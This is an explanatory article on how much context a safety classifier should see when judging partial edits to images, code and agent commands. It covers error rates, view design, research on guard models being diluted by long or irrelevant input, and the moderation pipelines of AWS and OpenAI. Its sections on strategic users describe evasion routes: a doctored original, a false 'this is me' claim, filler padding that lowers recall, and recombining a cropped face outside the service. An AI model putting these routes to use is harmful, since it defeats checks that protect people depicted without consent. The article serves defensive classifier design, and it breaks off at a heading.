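# How Much Context a Safety Classifier Should See When Judging a Partial Edit

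## Partial edits and the checks made on them

A partial edit changes part of an existing picture, text, program or system and leaves the rest alone. For example, a designer might replace one object in a photograph, a programmer might rewrite four lines of a long file, or an AI agent (a language model that carries out a task by running commands) might delete one folder on a server. Companies that offer AI tools for such work often check the edits with a safety classifier, which is a model or rule that decides whether to allow content or an action. The classifier may be a language model prompted to make that decision. Choosing what to show the classifier is awkward for a partial edit, because most of the result was there before the edit.

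A shop owner might mark the torso of a bare mannequin in a photograph and ask an image editor to fill in a striped bikini top. Someone else might mark the torso of a colleague photographed in a jumper and ask for the same top. The two generated patches can be nearly identical, each showing striped fabric over a smooth, skin-coloured surface. The mannequin edit harms nobody, but the edit of the colleague produces a sexualised picture of an identifiable person who never agreed to it.

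The two differ only in what lies outside the patch. Some of that is outside the picture too, since a shopper trying on swimwear online might ask for exactly this edit of her own photograph. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a "virtual try-on" feature of that kind. According to *Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025), AWS's description of the image model behind the feature, AWS customers who manipulate images of real people are responsible for obeying the law, including laws on biometric privacy and digital replicas.

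### Pictures, code and commands

Inpainting means generating new content inside a chosen area of an existing picture. The user marks that area with a mask. In AWS's version, the user supplies the picture, the mask and a short text instruction, and the model redraws the masked area while otherwise preserving the original. OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation* gives an example that uses a photograph of a sunlit lounge with a pool, a mask, and an instruction that the pool should contain a flamingo. The mask is a second image, and OpenAI's tool edits the photograph where the mask is fully transparent.

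The changed region is the set of pixels, lines or settings that an edit alters, and it can differ from the mask, which is the area the user marked. OpenAI warns that its model uses the mask as guidance and may not follow its exact shape. AWS warns that when a user layers a coat over other clothes in try-on, the model may add, remove or replace garments that were in the original. In outpainting, where the model replaces the background or extends the borders of a picture, AWS's mask marks the part to keep rather than the part to change. A check that crops the picture to the mask may therefore miss some of the edit. Comparing the result with the original is a more dependable way to find out what changed.

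For code, the usual record of a partial edit is a diff, a listing of the lines added to and removed from a file. A plus sign marks an added line and a minus sign a removed one, while lines common to both versions begin with a space, in the layout that GNU, a free-software project, documents for its own tools. A one-line change to a settings file looks like this:

```diff
 [server]
-debug = false
+debug = true
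```

This line is routine on a programmer's own laptop, but on a public website it may expose error messages full of internal detail to any visitor.

Diffs normally include a little of the surrounding file. GNU's *Unified Format* gives the default as three unchanged lines on either side of a change. The manual page *diff-context-options* (2025) gives the same default for the version-control program Git, which lets the user choose another number. Patch, the program that applies a diff to a file, typically needs at least three lines of context to work properly, but this is no reason to think three lines are enough for judging whether a change is dangerous.

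An AI agent changes things through tool calls, each of which is a single action that the agent requests, such as a shell command or a file edit. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model emits a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, other software carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation, where the model may make another request. For example, the shell command `rm -r build` deletes a folder called "build" and everything in it. Such a folder usually holds files that the next run of the compiler will recreate, but occasionally it holds the only copy of something.

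The natural time to check a tool call is after it is requested and before it runs. But when a tool runs on Anthropic's servers, as web search does, the application that started the conversation often can't check the call in time because it learns of the call only after it has finished.

### What the classifier returns

A safety classifier takes in content and returns a verdict, often with a score. OpenAI's moderation service, which developers can call from their own applications, is a typical example. It accepts text and images and returns an overall flag, along with a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1 for each category, such as violence or self-harm. A higher score means more confidence that the content belongs in that category. In one worked example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. That score describes what the frame contains, and a website's operators still have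 to decide whether they want to show war films. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic blocking decisions.

A low score also needs careful interpretation. Several categories, including hate and harassment, apply only to text, so an image sent without text scores 0 for them. A developer who did not know this could think the classifier had checked the image for these categories and found nothing. The input limits what a classifier can detect, however good the classifier is.

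To turn a score into a decision, the developer sets a threshold and blocks whatever scores above it. Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 edits, of which 20 are harmful, with these results:

| | Harmful edits | Harmless edits | All edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Let through | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| All | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that the classifier lets through, here 4 out of 20, or 20%. Recall is one minus this rate: the classifier caught 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the classifier blocks, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of blocked cases that were harmful, here 16 out of 65, or about 25%. So about three out of four people whose edits were blocked had done nothing wrong, even though the classifier blocked only one in twenty harmless edits.

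Raising the threshold tends to reduce false positives and increase false negatives, and lowering it does the opposite, as Google explains in its guidance for developers. With a stricter threshold, the classifier above might block only 12 of the harmful edits and 10 of the harmless ones. Precision would rise to about 55% and the false positive rate would fall to about 1%, but recall would drop to 60%. Google advises favouring recall when misses are worse than false alarms, and a low false positive rate when false alarms are worse. For the two bikini edits, a false alarm means that a shop owner has to dress the mannequin by hand, while a miss allows the picture of the colleague to be made.

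Precision also depends on how common harmful edits are, so precision measured in one setting is a poor guide to another. If 200 of the 1,000 edits were harmful instead of 20, with recall still at 80% and the false positive rate still at 5%, the classifier would block 160 harmful edits and 40 harmless ones. Its precision would rise from 25% to 80% even though the classifier had not improved. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is also misleading when harm is rare, because a rule that allowed all of the original 1,000 edits would be 98% accurate.

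### What a classifier could be shown

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while changing what the classifier receives can raise or lower both error rates together. Here, "view" means everything the classifier is given when it makes one decision. A view of a partial edit can draw on six kinds of material.

| Material | Edited photograph | Changed settings file | Agent's command |
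|---|---|---|---|
| The changed region | The new bikini top | The line `debug = true` | The files that `rm -r build` would delete |
| A margin around it | Neck, arms, a strip of background | Three lines above and below | The other files in the same project folder |
| The whole result | The finished photograph | The full file after the change | The project once the folder is gone |
| The original | The photograph as uploaded | The full file before the change | The project with the folder still in it |
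| The user's request | "Put her in this top" | "Find out why the page crashes" | "Free up some disk space" |
| Earlier steps | Previous edits to the same picture | Previous changes to the same program | Commands run so far, and their output |

The last column is less clear-cut than the others. If the classifier checks a command before it runs, the whole result does not exist yet, so the classifier can see only a prediction of it. Even identifying the changed region takes some work, because `rm -r build` does not list the files it would delete. An image service, by contrast, can generate the finished picture and hold it back until the check is done.

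Three combinations are common enough to name. An edit-only view contains only the changed region. A full-result view contains the whole picture or file as it will be after the edit. A before-and-after view contains both the original and the result, so that the classifier can compare them. The user's request and the earlier steps can accompany any of the three.

For the colleague's photograph, an edit-only view shows the classifier striped fabric and a skin-coloured surface, so it cannot tell the colleague from the mannequin. A full-result view adds a face, an office and a pair of hands, which rule out the mannequin. But the finished photograph could also be an ordinary snapshot of someone in a bikini, in which the user has changed the colour of the curtains. Only a before-and-after view shows that the person was wearing a jumper. None of these views shows whether the person consented. The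 request might suggest that they did or did not, but often there will be no evidence either way.

A diff shows the changed lines in both their old and new forms, plus a few unchanged lines around them. It does not fit neatly under any of the three names, but it works like a before-and-after view cropped to the area around the change. Without the surrounding lines, it is an edit-only view that also includes what the programmer removed.

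A wider view helps in this example, but extra context can also lead the classifier to react to material unrelated to the edit. Whether it improves the verdict depends on conditions described in the next section.

### A forbidden result and a harmful change

How much the classifier should see also depends on what the check is for. The check may have to determine whether the finished picture, file or system contains something the rules forbid, or whether this edit caused the violation.

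Suppose a newspaper's picture editor uploads a war photograph with a badly wounded soldier in the foreground and asks an image tool to remove a speck of dust from the sky. The tool's rules ban images of graphic injury. The finished picture breaks those rules because it shows the wound, but the wound was already in the original and the edit changed only the sky. A classifier that checks only the finished picture will block this repair and every other repair to the photograph.

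Whether that block counts as a false positive depends on what the service meant the classifier to judge. This affects the error rates defined above, because they can be calculated only after someone has sorted the cases into harmful and harmless. Two teams could run the same classifier on the same thousand edits and report different false positive rates because one counted the dusty photograph as harmful and the other did not.

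There are respectable reasons to care about the change. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October 2025 version of the company's public description of how its models should behave, told the model to comply with limited requests to transform material that the user had directly provided, such as translating or summarising it, even where the output would ordinarily be off limits as "restricted or sensitive" content. The reasoning was about added risk. A user who already has a text gains little capacity for harm from a version with better grammar, and many other tools could do the same job. The permission stopped where the model would begin to contribute: it was not to add new disallowed content, refine dangerous details or fill in missing parts. The rule covered information only, so a model could not justify a prohibited action by calling it a translation. (OpenAI reorganised the document around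 five values a year later, a change it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.)

For some material, though, it does not matter what the edit changed. The *Model Spec* exception applied only to the policies on restricted and sensitive content. Child sexual abuse material is the clearest example of something no service should handle, whoever introduced it, and AWS blocks a request when it detects apparent material of this kind in the image the user uploads, before there is any edit to assess.

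Programmers have long had to separate the two questions, because old code often has existing faults. Semgrep, a tool that searches source code for security problems, can run a full scan or a diff-aware scan. A full scan covers the code as it stands. Semgrep's *How to trigger diff-aware scans* describes the other mode, which scans the code before and after a baseline and reports only new findings. If a file has contained an exposed password for years and a programmer corrects a spelling mistake in a comment, the full scan should report the password and the diff-aware scan should not. The password is still a problem, but it isn't a reason to reject the spelling correction.

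The full result can also look acceptable when the edit is not. Many services allow pictures of adults in bikinis, so a rule about what pictures may contain would allow the colleague's photograph. The edit is wrong because somebody made it from a photograph of a person in a jumper without asking them. A classifier that sees only the full result doesn't have that information, however good it is.

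## Why extra context can improve or worsen a verdict

To describe when a wider view is worth having, let x be the original picture, file or system, x′ the result of the edit, u the user's request and h the history of earlier steps. The correct answer Y is 1 if the edit is harmful under the service's rules and 0 if it is not. The developer assembles the view V from x, x′, u and h. A full-result view is x′ alone, and a before-and-after view is the pair (x, x′).

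Y can depend on facts outside all four, such as the colleague's consent, so even a classifier that made perfect use of everything the service holds would sometimes be wrong.

### What an ideal classifier could do

Extra context would never make a classifier worse on average if the classifier knew exactly how often each possible view goes with a harmful edit and always gave the verdict with the lower expected loss. Any rule for the narrow view can also be used with the wide one by ignoring the added material, so the best rule for the wide view is at least as good as the best rule for the narrow one.

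Suppose 100 edits all produce the same striped patch, and 30 of them are harmful. A classifier that sees only the patch has to treat all 100 alike. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, its best choice is to allow every edit and make 30 mistakes. Seeing the rest of the picture would let it separate the 60 edits on mannequins, all harmless, from the 40 on people, 30 of which are harmful. Blocking the 40 edits on people would reduce the mistakes to 10. Adding the time of day instead would not help if about 30% of edits were harmful at every hour, because the classifier would still allow every edit and make the same 30 mistakes.

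*Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features* (Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, 2012), a paper about diagnosing disease in sheep, proves this for a simple case with two classes and independent yes-or-no features. A new feature splits each group of identical-looking cases in two, and the mistakes in the two parts never add up to more than the mistakes in the whole group. The paper also shows that testing features one at a time is risky, because a feature that doesn't reduce the error alone can become useful once another is present, and a later feature can bring a bigger gain than an earlier one. In one example, the first feature lowers the error from 30% to 22% and the second lowers it to 12.3%. Similarly, in the example of the colleague's photograph, neither the original nor the result looks wrong alone.

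Decision theory has a more general form of the argument, which Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* traces to a 1967 paper by I. J. Good. Neth's example is a bet on either of two evenly matched horses that pays $1 or loses $2, so the sensible choice is not to bet. If an accurate weather forecast would make one horse or the other 75% likely to win, reading it first raises the expected payoff from zero to 25 cents. The proof assumes that the bettor is certain to use the forecast correctly, and Neth argues that people who doubt this about themselves can be right to refuse free information. Neth adds that the argument fails when one person decides what another should learn before choosing. A developer who chooses what a classifier sees is in much the same position.

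The argument also applies only when the wide view contains all the information in the narrow one. A full-result view doesn't meet this condition, because it lacks the edit-only view's information about which pixels are new. Given only the finished war photograph, even an ideal classifier couldn't tell whether the wound was in the upload or the user had added it. The argument therefore doesn't establish which of these two views is better. It does imply that a before-and-after view is at least as good as either, because comparing x with x′ recovers the changed region.

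### What real classifiers do with the extra material

For a real classifier f, the error splits into two parts:

error of f with view V = best achievable error with V + shortfall of f with V

The best achievable error is the error an ideal classifier would make with the same view. The shortfall is the extra error f makes by using that view imperfectly, and it is never negative. When a view grows, the best achievable error falls or stays the same, but the shortfall can rise or fall. The wider view therefore helps only if the best achievable error falls by more than the shortfall rises. In the striped-patch example, a classifier might make 32 mistakes with the patch alone and 35 with the whole picture. The best achievable error falls by 20 mistakes, but the shortfall rises by 23, from 2 to 25, so the classifier makes 3 more mistakes with the wider view.

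Extra context can worsen a verdict because a trained classifier may not ignore what it doesn't need. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) measure how much information a limited observer, such as a particular family of models, can get out of an input. They prove that extra input never reduces this amount if the family includes models that give the same prediction whatever the input says, a condition they call "optional ignorance". Many machine-learning models meet this condition, often by setting some weights to zero. But the proof is about the best model in the family, and training may produce a different one. Kuncheva and colleagues describe the "peaking phenomenon", in which a trained classifier gets worse after a certain number of features because a finite set of examples gives only rough estimates of the probabilities. *Classifier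 Technology and the Illusion of Progress* similarly states that adding variables can't increase misclassification, leaving aside overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of the training data.

The theory also explains why processing a view can help even when it adds no information. An encrypted message contains the same information as the decrypted one, but an observer who can't break the code can use only the decrypted one. Likewise, outlining the changed region on a pair of photographs adds nothing that an ideal classifier couldn't work out, but it might help a real one considerably.

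Both parts of the error show up in an experiment by Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*. They built 60 pairs that share a request but differ in one small region of the image, usually less than 3% of it. For example, the user asks whether it is safe to cross, and the traffic light is red in only one of the two images. They also built 57 pairs that share an image but differ in one word of the request. Three vision-language models (models that take both pictures and text) judged each combination of image and request safe or unsafe.

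When the image was missing, blank or swapped for another, the number of text pairs that the models judged correctly fell by 41% to 64%, as expected when the view lacks the deciding fact. A written caption reversed most of that drop. On the image pairs, the deciding fact was in the view, yet the models called an unsafe image safe 78 times. In 61 of those cases, the same model correctly answered a direct question about the changed item, such as whether the light was red. More context would not have helped in most of these cases, because the model had already detected the hazard but its verdict didn't reflect it. Strengthening the internal connections that carry information from the image to the text that follows corrected 32 of 59 missed hazards, while none of four other methods corrected more than 18.

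### Backgrounds and long inputs

In images, much of the shortfall may come from backgrounds. Large vision-language models still associate objects with their usual scenes, which can lead them to report objects that aren't there (*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models*, 2026). A safety classifier that makes the same associations might react to a bedroom or a hospital ward and give little weight to the edit.

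Removing the background does not always help, though. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes tests in which plain backgrounds considerably improved recognition when the object was clearly visible. When only the object's silhouette remained, the models did better with the background left in. By analogy, a margin around an edit should help most when the changed region is hard to interpret alone, as the striped patch is.

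One way to test whether a classifier relies on the surroundings is to hold them fixed. *SafetyPairs* (2025) does this with more than 1,500 pairs of images, made with an editing model that changed only the feature that makes a picture unsafe. If a classifier gives both pictures in a pair the same verdict, it has either missed the change or based its verdict on what the pictures share.

The evidence on text is more extensive. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short harmless and harmful passages inside neutral Wikipedia text and tested guard models, which are language models trained to label text safe or unsafe, in 15 configurations. As the total length grew from about 250 words to about 32,000, the average share of harmful passages the models caught fell from 76% to 25%. The share of harmless passages they let through barely changed, so the added text mostly made the models miss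 harmful passages.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether length alone caused the loss. When they filled the same space with copies of the harmful passage, recall fell only from 85% to 68%, which suggests that most of the loss came from dilution. In a further test on six of the models, recall was 48% with the full input and 70% with only the harmful passage visible. Keeping an equal amount of random filler instead lowered recall to 24%, so the improvement came from which text was kept, not from shortening the input. The models varied widely, with one going from 86% recall to almost none and another from 84% to 69%.

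Much smaller additions can also change verdicts. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guard models on 6,795 harmful requests, with and without five harmless Wikipedia extracts added to each. The extracts flipped about 11% of verdicts, and 72% of those flips were from right to wrong. Adding just one extract produced most of this effect. On harmless requests, however, about two thirds of the flips were corrections, because the extracts pushed verdicts towards "safe" whatever the request was. Telling the models to ignore the extracts reduced the number of flips for three of the five models, but raised the proportion of flips that were for the worse in four of them. Such an instruction therefore does not seem to be a reliable way to stop extra context from affecting verdicts.

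The padding in these experiments was bland, and it pushed verdicts towards "safe". If the unchanged part of an edited picture looks alarming, I expect it to push verdicts towards false alarms, though neither experiment tested that.

The results are mixed. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 models short explanations of unfamiliar terms in the requests they were judging. On requests that used recent slang or referred to recent events, the right explanation raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.06, or about 10%. An explanation that belonged to a different request did no noticeable harm. Most of these models were general-purpose and the irrelevant text was brief, whereas Chen and colleagues tested specialised guard models and added far more text. It is hard to say which of these differences contributes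 more to the differing results.

Research on tasks other than safety is similarly mixed. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) found that models could recite every relevant fact from a long input and still do worse at using those facts, even when the extra length was only blank space. In tests of newer models for *GraphNIAH* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over networks of linked facts, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% at every length from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, a change too small for the test to distinguish from chance. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents cut scores on a diagnostic test by 30% to 40%, and that training on examples with irrelevant context reduced the loss to 10%. In code review, *SWE-PRBench*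 (Kumar, 2026) found that all eight models did worse with the fullest context than with the diff and a summary.

I think distraction is a weakness of particular models, not an inevitable result of showing a classifier more context. Developers therefore have to measure it in the classifier they use, and they should check individual answers as well as the average. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) warns that the average can stay stable even when irrelevant context flips individual answers.

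Shortening the context is safe only if the relevant evidence remains. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) compares two ways of keeping a quarter of a long conversation. Cutting without regard to relevance preserved the relevant exchange in only 26% of cases, and Claude Opus's score fell by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cutting only the irrelevant parts limited the fall to 0.06. Partial edits make it easier to choose what to keep because comparing x and x′ shows exactly where the new material is, but the comparison doesn't show which of the old material is needed to understand it.

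### When the user controls part of the view

The argument about the ideal classifier depends on people making the same edits when the view changes, but some will adapt. The user uploads x, writes u and shapes much of h through earlier requests. Someone who wants the bikini picture of a colleague could write "this is me" in the request. They could also paint out the jumper in another program and upload the doctored photograph as the original, so a before-and-after comparison shows only a top being added to bare skin. The finished picture is harder to fake in this way because it has to contain what the user wants.

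*Strategic Classification* (2015) treats the problem as a game. One player publishes a classifier, and the other then alters the input, at some cost, to get a better verdict. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how much weight a decision-maker should give to a signal that people can manipulate, such as a credit score. In their model,

signal = true quality + m × β × gaming ability

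where β is the weight that the decision-maker gives the signal and m is how easy the signal is to manipulate. The more the decision depends on the signal, the more people distort it, and the less it reveals about their true quality.

In Frankel and Kartik's numerical example, a decision-maker who doesn't expect manipulation might set the weight β at 1. One who keeps re-estimating β from fresh data might settle at 0.7, the weight justified by the data people produce in response to it. The best choice is lower still, perhaps 0.6. People manipulate less at that weight, so their data would justify raising it to 0.75, but the decision-maker has to keep it at 0.6. For a safety classifier, this is a reason to give the user's explanation less weight than its past accuracy would justify, and to be careful about retraining on recent cases.

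Part of the original argument still holds with this kind of commitment. If the developer can credibly promise that the classifier will ignore the user's explanation, receiving it does no harm, because nobody gains by lying. But a classifier that always makes the best use of what it receives can do worse when it receives more. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) shows that information can leave the person receiving a message strictly worse off. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, find cases in which a noisier signal leads to more accurate outcomes.

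Anyone who can add text to a classifier's input can also exploit this shortfall by adding the kind of bland filler that lowered recall in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Their paper cites published attacks that spread harmful instructions across long prompts.

### An invented example with 100,000 edits

This example uses invented numbers to show how to decide whether a wider view is worth the false alarms it causes. An image service receives 100,000 edits, of which 1,000 are harmful. Of the 99,000 harmless edits, 19,800 are to pictures whose unchanged part is permitted but looks sensitive, such as medical photographs or paintings of nudes. The other 79,200 are to pictures without such content.

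An edit-only check has 70% recall and a false positive rate of 0.5% on both plain and sensitive-looking pictures. A full-result check has 92% recall, but its false positive rate is 10% on sensitive-looking pictures and still 0.5% on plain ones.

| | Edit-only check | Full-result check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful edits caught | 700 | 920 |
| Harmful edits missed | 300 | 80 |
| False alarms on plain pictures | 396 | 396 |
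| False alarms on sensitive-looking pictures | 99 | 1,980 |
| All false alarms | 495 | 2,376 |
| Precision | 59% | 28% |

The edit-only check misses 300 harmful edits and raises 495 false alarms, while the full-result check misses 80 and raises 2,376. The full-result check therefore catches 220 more harmful edits but raises 1,881 more false alarms, or about 8.6 for each extra catch. It is the better choice when a miss is more than about 8.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

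If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the edit-only check is better, with errors equivalent to 1,995 false alarms against 2,776 for the full-result check. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the full-result check is better, at 10,376 against 30,495. A service might reasonably treat a miss as about that bad for sexualised pictures of real people and much less bad for mild swearing on a T-shirt, in which case the same check would not suit both rules.

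The break-even point also depends on how common sensitive-looking pictures are. If they make up a share s of the harmless edits, the full-result check raises 99,000 × s × (0.10 − 0.005) extra false alarms. Dividing that by the 220 extra catches gives a break-even ratio of about 43 × s.

| Share of harmless edits in sensitive-looking pictures | Extra false alarms | Break-even r | Cheaper check at r = 5 | Cheaper check at r = 20 |
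|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94 | 0.4 | Full-result | Full-result |
| 5% | 470 | 2.1 | Full-result | Full-result |
| 20% | 1,881 | 8.6 | Edit-only | Full-result |
| 50% | About 4,700 | 21.4 | Edit-only | Edit-only |

So the same classifier could suit a service for estate agents but not a medical publisher. The choice also depends on how rare harmful edits are. If only 100 of the 100,000 edits were harmful and the rates stayed the same, the full-result check would catch 22 more of them, and the break-even ratio would rise to about 86.

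The 10% false positive rate on sensitive-looking pictures has two possible causes, with different remedies. The full-result view doesn't show which parts of the picture are new, so even an ideal classifier might have to block some harmless edits. Supplying the original could fix that. The classifier may also be too sensitive to content that the rules permit. If the false alarms continue after it receives the original, missing information about what changed can't be the explanation, and the developer needs to improve the classifier or the way it receives the material. If either remedy cut the rate from 10% to 2%, only 297 extra false alarms would remain, and the break-even ratio would fall from 8.6 to about 1.4.

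## What the checks receive in an image-editing service

An image service can usually stop an edit at several points, some before the model generates anything and some after, and the check at each point receives different inputs. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a town councillor holding a paper cup at a school fair, marks the cup and asks for a half-empty vodka bottle instead. The service should refuse, because its rules forbid misleading pictures of real people.

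### One edit from request to delivery

The first input is the user's request. A check that reads only the words "replace the cup with a half-empty vodka bottle" can't tell this user from someone designing a drinks advert. Often the text gives even less information. In AWS's virtual try-on, users supply a product picture instead of a written instruction, so a text check has nothing to read. A sample request in OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* is to dress a woman using "the provided clothing images", which could show raincoats or underwear. In a conversation, a follow-up request may be as short as "Now make it look realistic", as in OpenAI's example with a picture of a cat hugging an otter.

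The uploaded picture shows the councillor, the fair and the cup, and nothing in it breaks a rule. Checking the upload can stop material that no service should handle, but it can't reveal what the user plans to do with a harmless photograph. The upload may also be an earlier edit of the photograph the user started with. OpenAI advises people to edit in rounds, feeding each result back in and asking for one change at a time. A user could swap the cup for a bottle of water in the first round and change the label to vodka in the second. The pictures from before and after the second round would differ only in the label, so the service has to decide whether to compare each result with the previous version or the first upload.

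The mask shows the cup's location and rough shape, but not what will replace it. Together, the request, the picture and the mask are enough for a classifier to work out the intended edit. This is the earliest point at which a check could recognise the harm, and stopping the edit here also avoids generating a picture. But the classifier still has to predict the result. AWS warns that its model fills in whatever the request leaves unspecified, and that the result may contain things the user didn't expect.

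Once the model has drawn the bottle, the service can check the result. Some editors deliver the generated picture as it is, while others paste the new part over the original so that the rest stays unchanged. A check that runs before the pasting may receive a different picture from the one the user gets. The pasting can also happen outside the service. OpenAI tells developers to combine the edit with the original themselves if they need part of a picture to stay identical, pixel for pixel.

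For an honest user, that combined picture will be almost the same as the one OpenAI checked. But a dishonest user could crop the councillor's face out of the photograph, ask the service to draw the bottle in the unidentified person's hand, and then put the face back on their own computer, so the service would never receive the finished picture.

If the user uploads the whole photograph, the last check before delivery can examine a picture of a councillor at a school fair with a bottle of vodka. It can detect that the edit added the bottle only if it also receives the original.

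### Why the mask is a poor boundary

Checking only the masked part of the result would take the least compute, but some models redraw far more than that part. In the developer-forum thread *Mask is completely ignored in the image edit api*, a member quotes OpenAI's documentation, which contrasts the older DALL·E 2 with the GPT Image models and describes masking in the newer ones as "entirely prompt-based". The member adds that the model redraws the whole picture and tries to reproduce the unmasked area. In a reply quoted in *Image editing / inpainting with a mask for gpt-image-1 replaces the entire image*, OpenAI's support staff called this a known limitation of gpt-image-1 and said that DALL·E 2 still worked as expected, with somewhat lower image quality.

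In another thread, *Gpt-image-1 problems with mask edits*, apparently the same staff replied that a masked edit could affect nearby areas or sometimes regenerate most of the picture, and that the model handled masks in blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. If every block that touches the mask is open to change, a square mask 100 pixels wide opens up a square between 112 and 128 pixels wide, which is up to 64% more area than the user marked.

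Newer models are more precise. In an example for GPT-Image-2.6, the user drew a red circle on a transparent overlay to mark a striped vase, supplied no mask, and asked for a blue vase. Both versions of the model recoloured the vase and kept the dried stems in it. OpenAI still tells developers to check the rest of the picture against the original for other changes.

Photoshop users noticed a similar problem with Generative Fill, Adobe's inpainting tool. ArtificialSweetener (2024), in *Changes to Generative Fill*, complained that edits had begun to alter the image 10 to 20 pixels outside the selection. In one demonstration, the user carefully selected some hair beside an ear and the ear changed too. Its tip still changed after the user shrank the selection by 5 pixels. On 5 December 2024 an Adobe employee confirmed that the "pixel buffer", a strip around the selection that the tool can also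 alter, was larger in version 26.1 than in 26.0. Another user was still complaining about the problem in August 2025.

A fixed-width buffer matters most for small edits. Adding a 10-pixel buffer on every side increases the area of a 1,000-pixel-wide square by about 4%, but makes the area of a 10-pixel-wide square nine times as large.

A mask can also cover more than the edit changes. When a user of AWS's Nova Canvas draws a box around part of a living room, the model finds the main object in the box and uses its outline as a guide, so much of the box may stay the same. It can also be unclear which part of a mask marks the edit. According to OpenAI's guide, the model edits the transparent part, but the forum reply about 16-pixel blocks gives the opposite rule. A developer who followed the wrong rule would check everything except the part that changed.

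Comparing the result with the original avoids these mistakes, but the developer has to set a tolerance for small differences. A model that redraws the whole picture may alter nearly every pixel slightly, so a tolerance that is too low would mark the whole picture as edited. If the tolerance is too high, the comparison may miss a subtly altered face.

### What one open-source checker receives

Anyone can read an open-source editor's code to see what its safety checker receives. MimicBrush is an inpainting program adapted from Diffusers, a library of image-generation code by Hugging Face (2023). It runs its safety checker once, on the picture the model produces. The checker therefore has a full-result view, without the request, the mask or the original. For each picture, the program reports whether the checker found "not-safe-for-work" content.

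The program runs the check only after converting the model's compressed internal version of the picture into ordinary pixels. If a developer asks for the compressed version instead, the program skips the check. A developer can also turn the checker off, and the program then prints a warning that strongly recommends keeping it on in anything public. AWS doesn't let customers configure or turn off the filters on Nova Canvas.

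The same code helps explain why edits spill past the mask. For one kind of model, it resets the area outside the mask to match the original at every step of generation. For other kinds, it gives the model the mask as an extra input but doesn't restore the area outside the mask during generation.

PyImageSearch, a site that teaches computer vision, says preserving the unmasked area is a frequent problem with Diffusers. It recommends the `apply_overlay` function, which pastes the original image back outside the mask. If a developer applies this to a finished output, the built-in checker has already run and doesn't check the recombined picture. The checked and recombined pictures will usually be very similar, but the pasting could remove something offensive that the model drew outside the mask, or restore something from the original that the model had smoothed away.

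### Four documented designs

AWS and OpenAI have described their checks in enough detail to compare. The most useful description for Nova Canvas is AWS's *Error handling*, a page for developers. OpenAI describes its checks in three system cards, which are safety documents released alongside a model: the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) for a video generator, the *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026), and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026).

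| Service | Before generation | After generation |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Canvas | Filters on the text and the input image | Filters on the generated pictures |
| Sora 2 at launch | Limits on uploads that show photorealistic people; checks on the prompt | Checks on video frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | Checks on the request, then on all text and image inputs | Check on the final picture |
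| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | The same stages, plus combined analysis of input images and prompts | Check on the final picture |

Nova Canvas returns a different message depending on what its filters blocked. If the text failed, the user sees a request to adjust the prompt, and if the uploaded picture failed, a request to use a different one. When the filters block the output, the developer's software receives a successful response with an error field that shows whether all of the pictures failed or only some. The only mask error AWS mentions is a format error, which occurs if the mask contains any colour other than pure black or white.

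These messages would let a developer count how often each filter blocks harmless work. But none of them covers a picture and an instruction that are each acceptable but harmful together. AWS may well check the pair internally. If it doesn't, only the output filters can block the councillor edit, and they would have to flag a picture of somebody holding a bottle.

With Sora 2, OpenAI avoided part of the problem by limiting what people could upload. At the launch in September 2025, it restricted uploads that showed a photorealistic person, whatever the user wanted to do with them. A service can enforce such a rule without seeing the edit, but the rule treats someone who wants to brighten the background of a family photograph the same as someone who wants to humiliate a colleague. OpenAI also blocked videos of real people unless those people had opted in through a feature called "cameo", which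 gave OpenAI a record of their consent.

Sora 2's earlier checks also passed some information to later ones. If a classifier detected a possible minor in an upload, OpenAI applied tighter safety thresholds to whatever the user generated from it, so the later checks could take account of the original without examining it again.

ChatGPT Images 2.0 screens the request first. A "safety reasoning model", trained to apply OpenAI's content policies to text and pictures, then examines all the inputs, and later the final picture before the user sees it. Generation stops if any input violates a policy, so the service would presumably refuse a user who uploads a forbidden picture to blur the forbidden part. But the councillor's photograph and the request for a bottle would each pass if the model judged them separately.

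OpenAI says the combined analysis in Images 2.5 is meant to evaluate "potential malicious edits", and that the safety model is trained to reason about the intent of a prompt as well as about policies. The analysis covers the request and the picture together before generation. OpenAI's description of the last check still mentions only the final image, with no comparison against the upload.

### How much the separate checks caught

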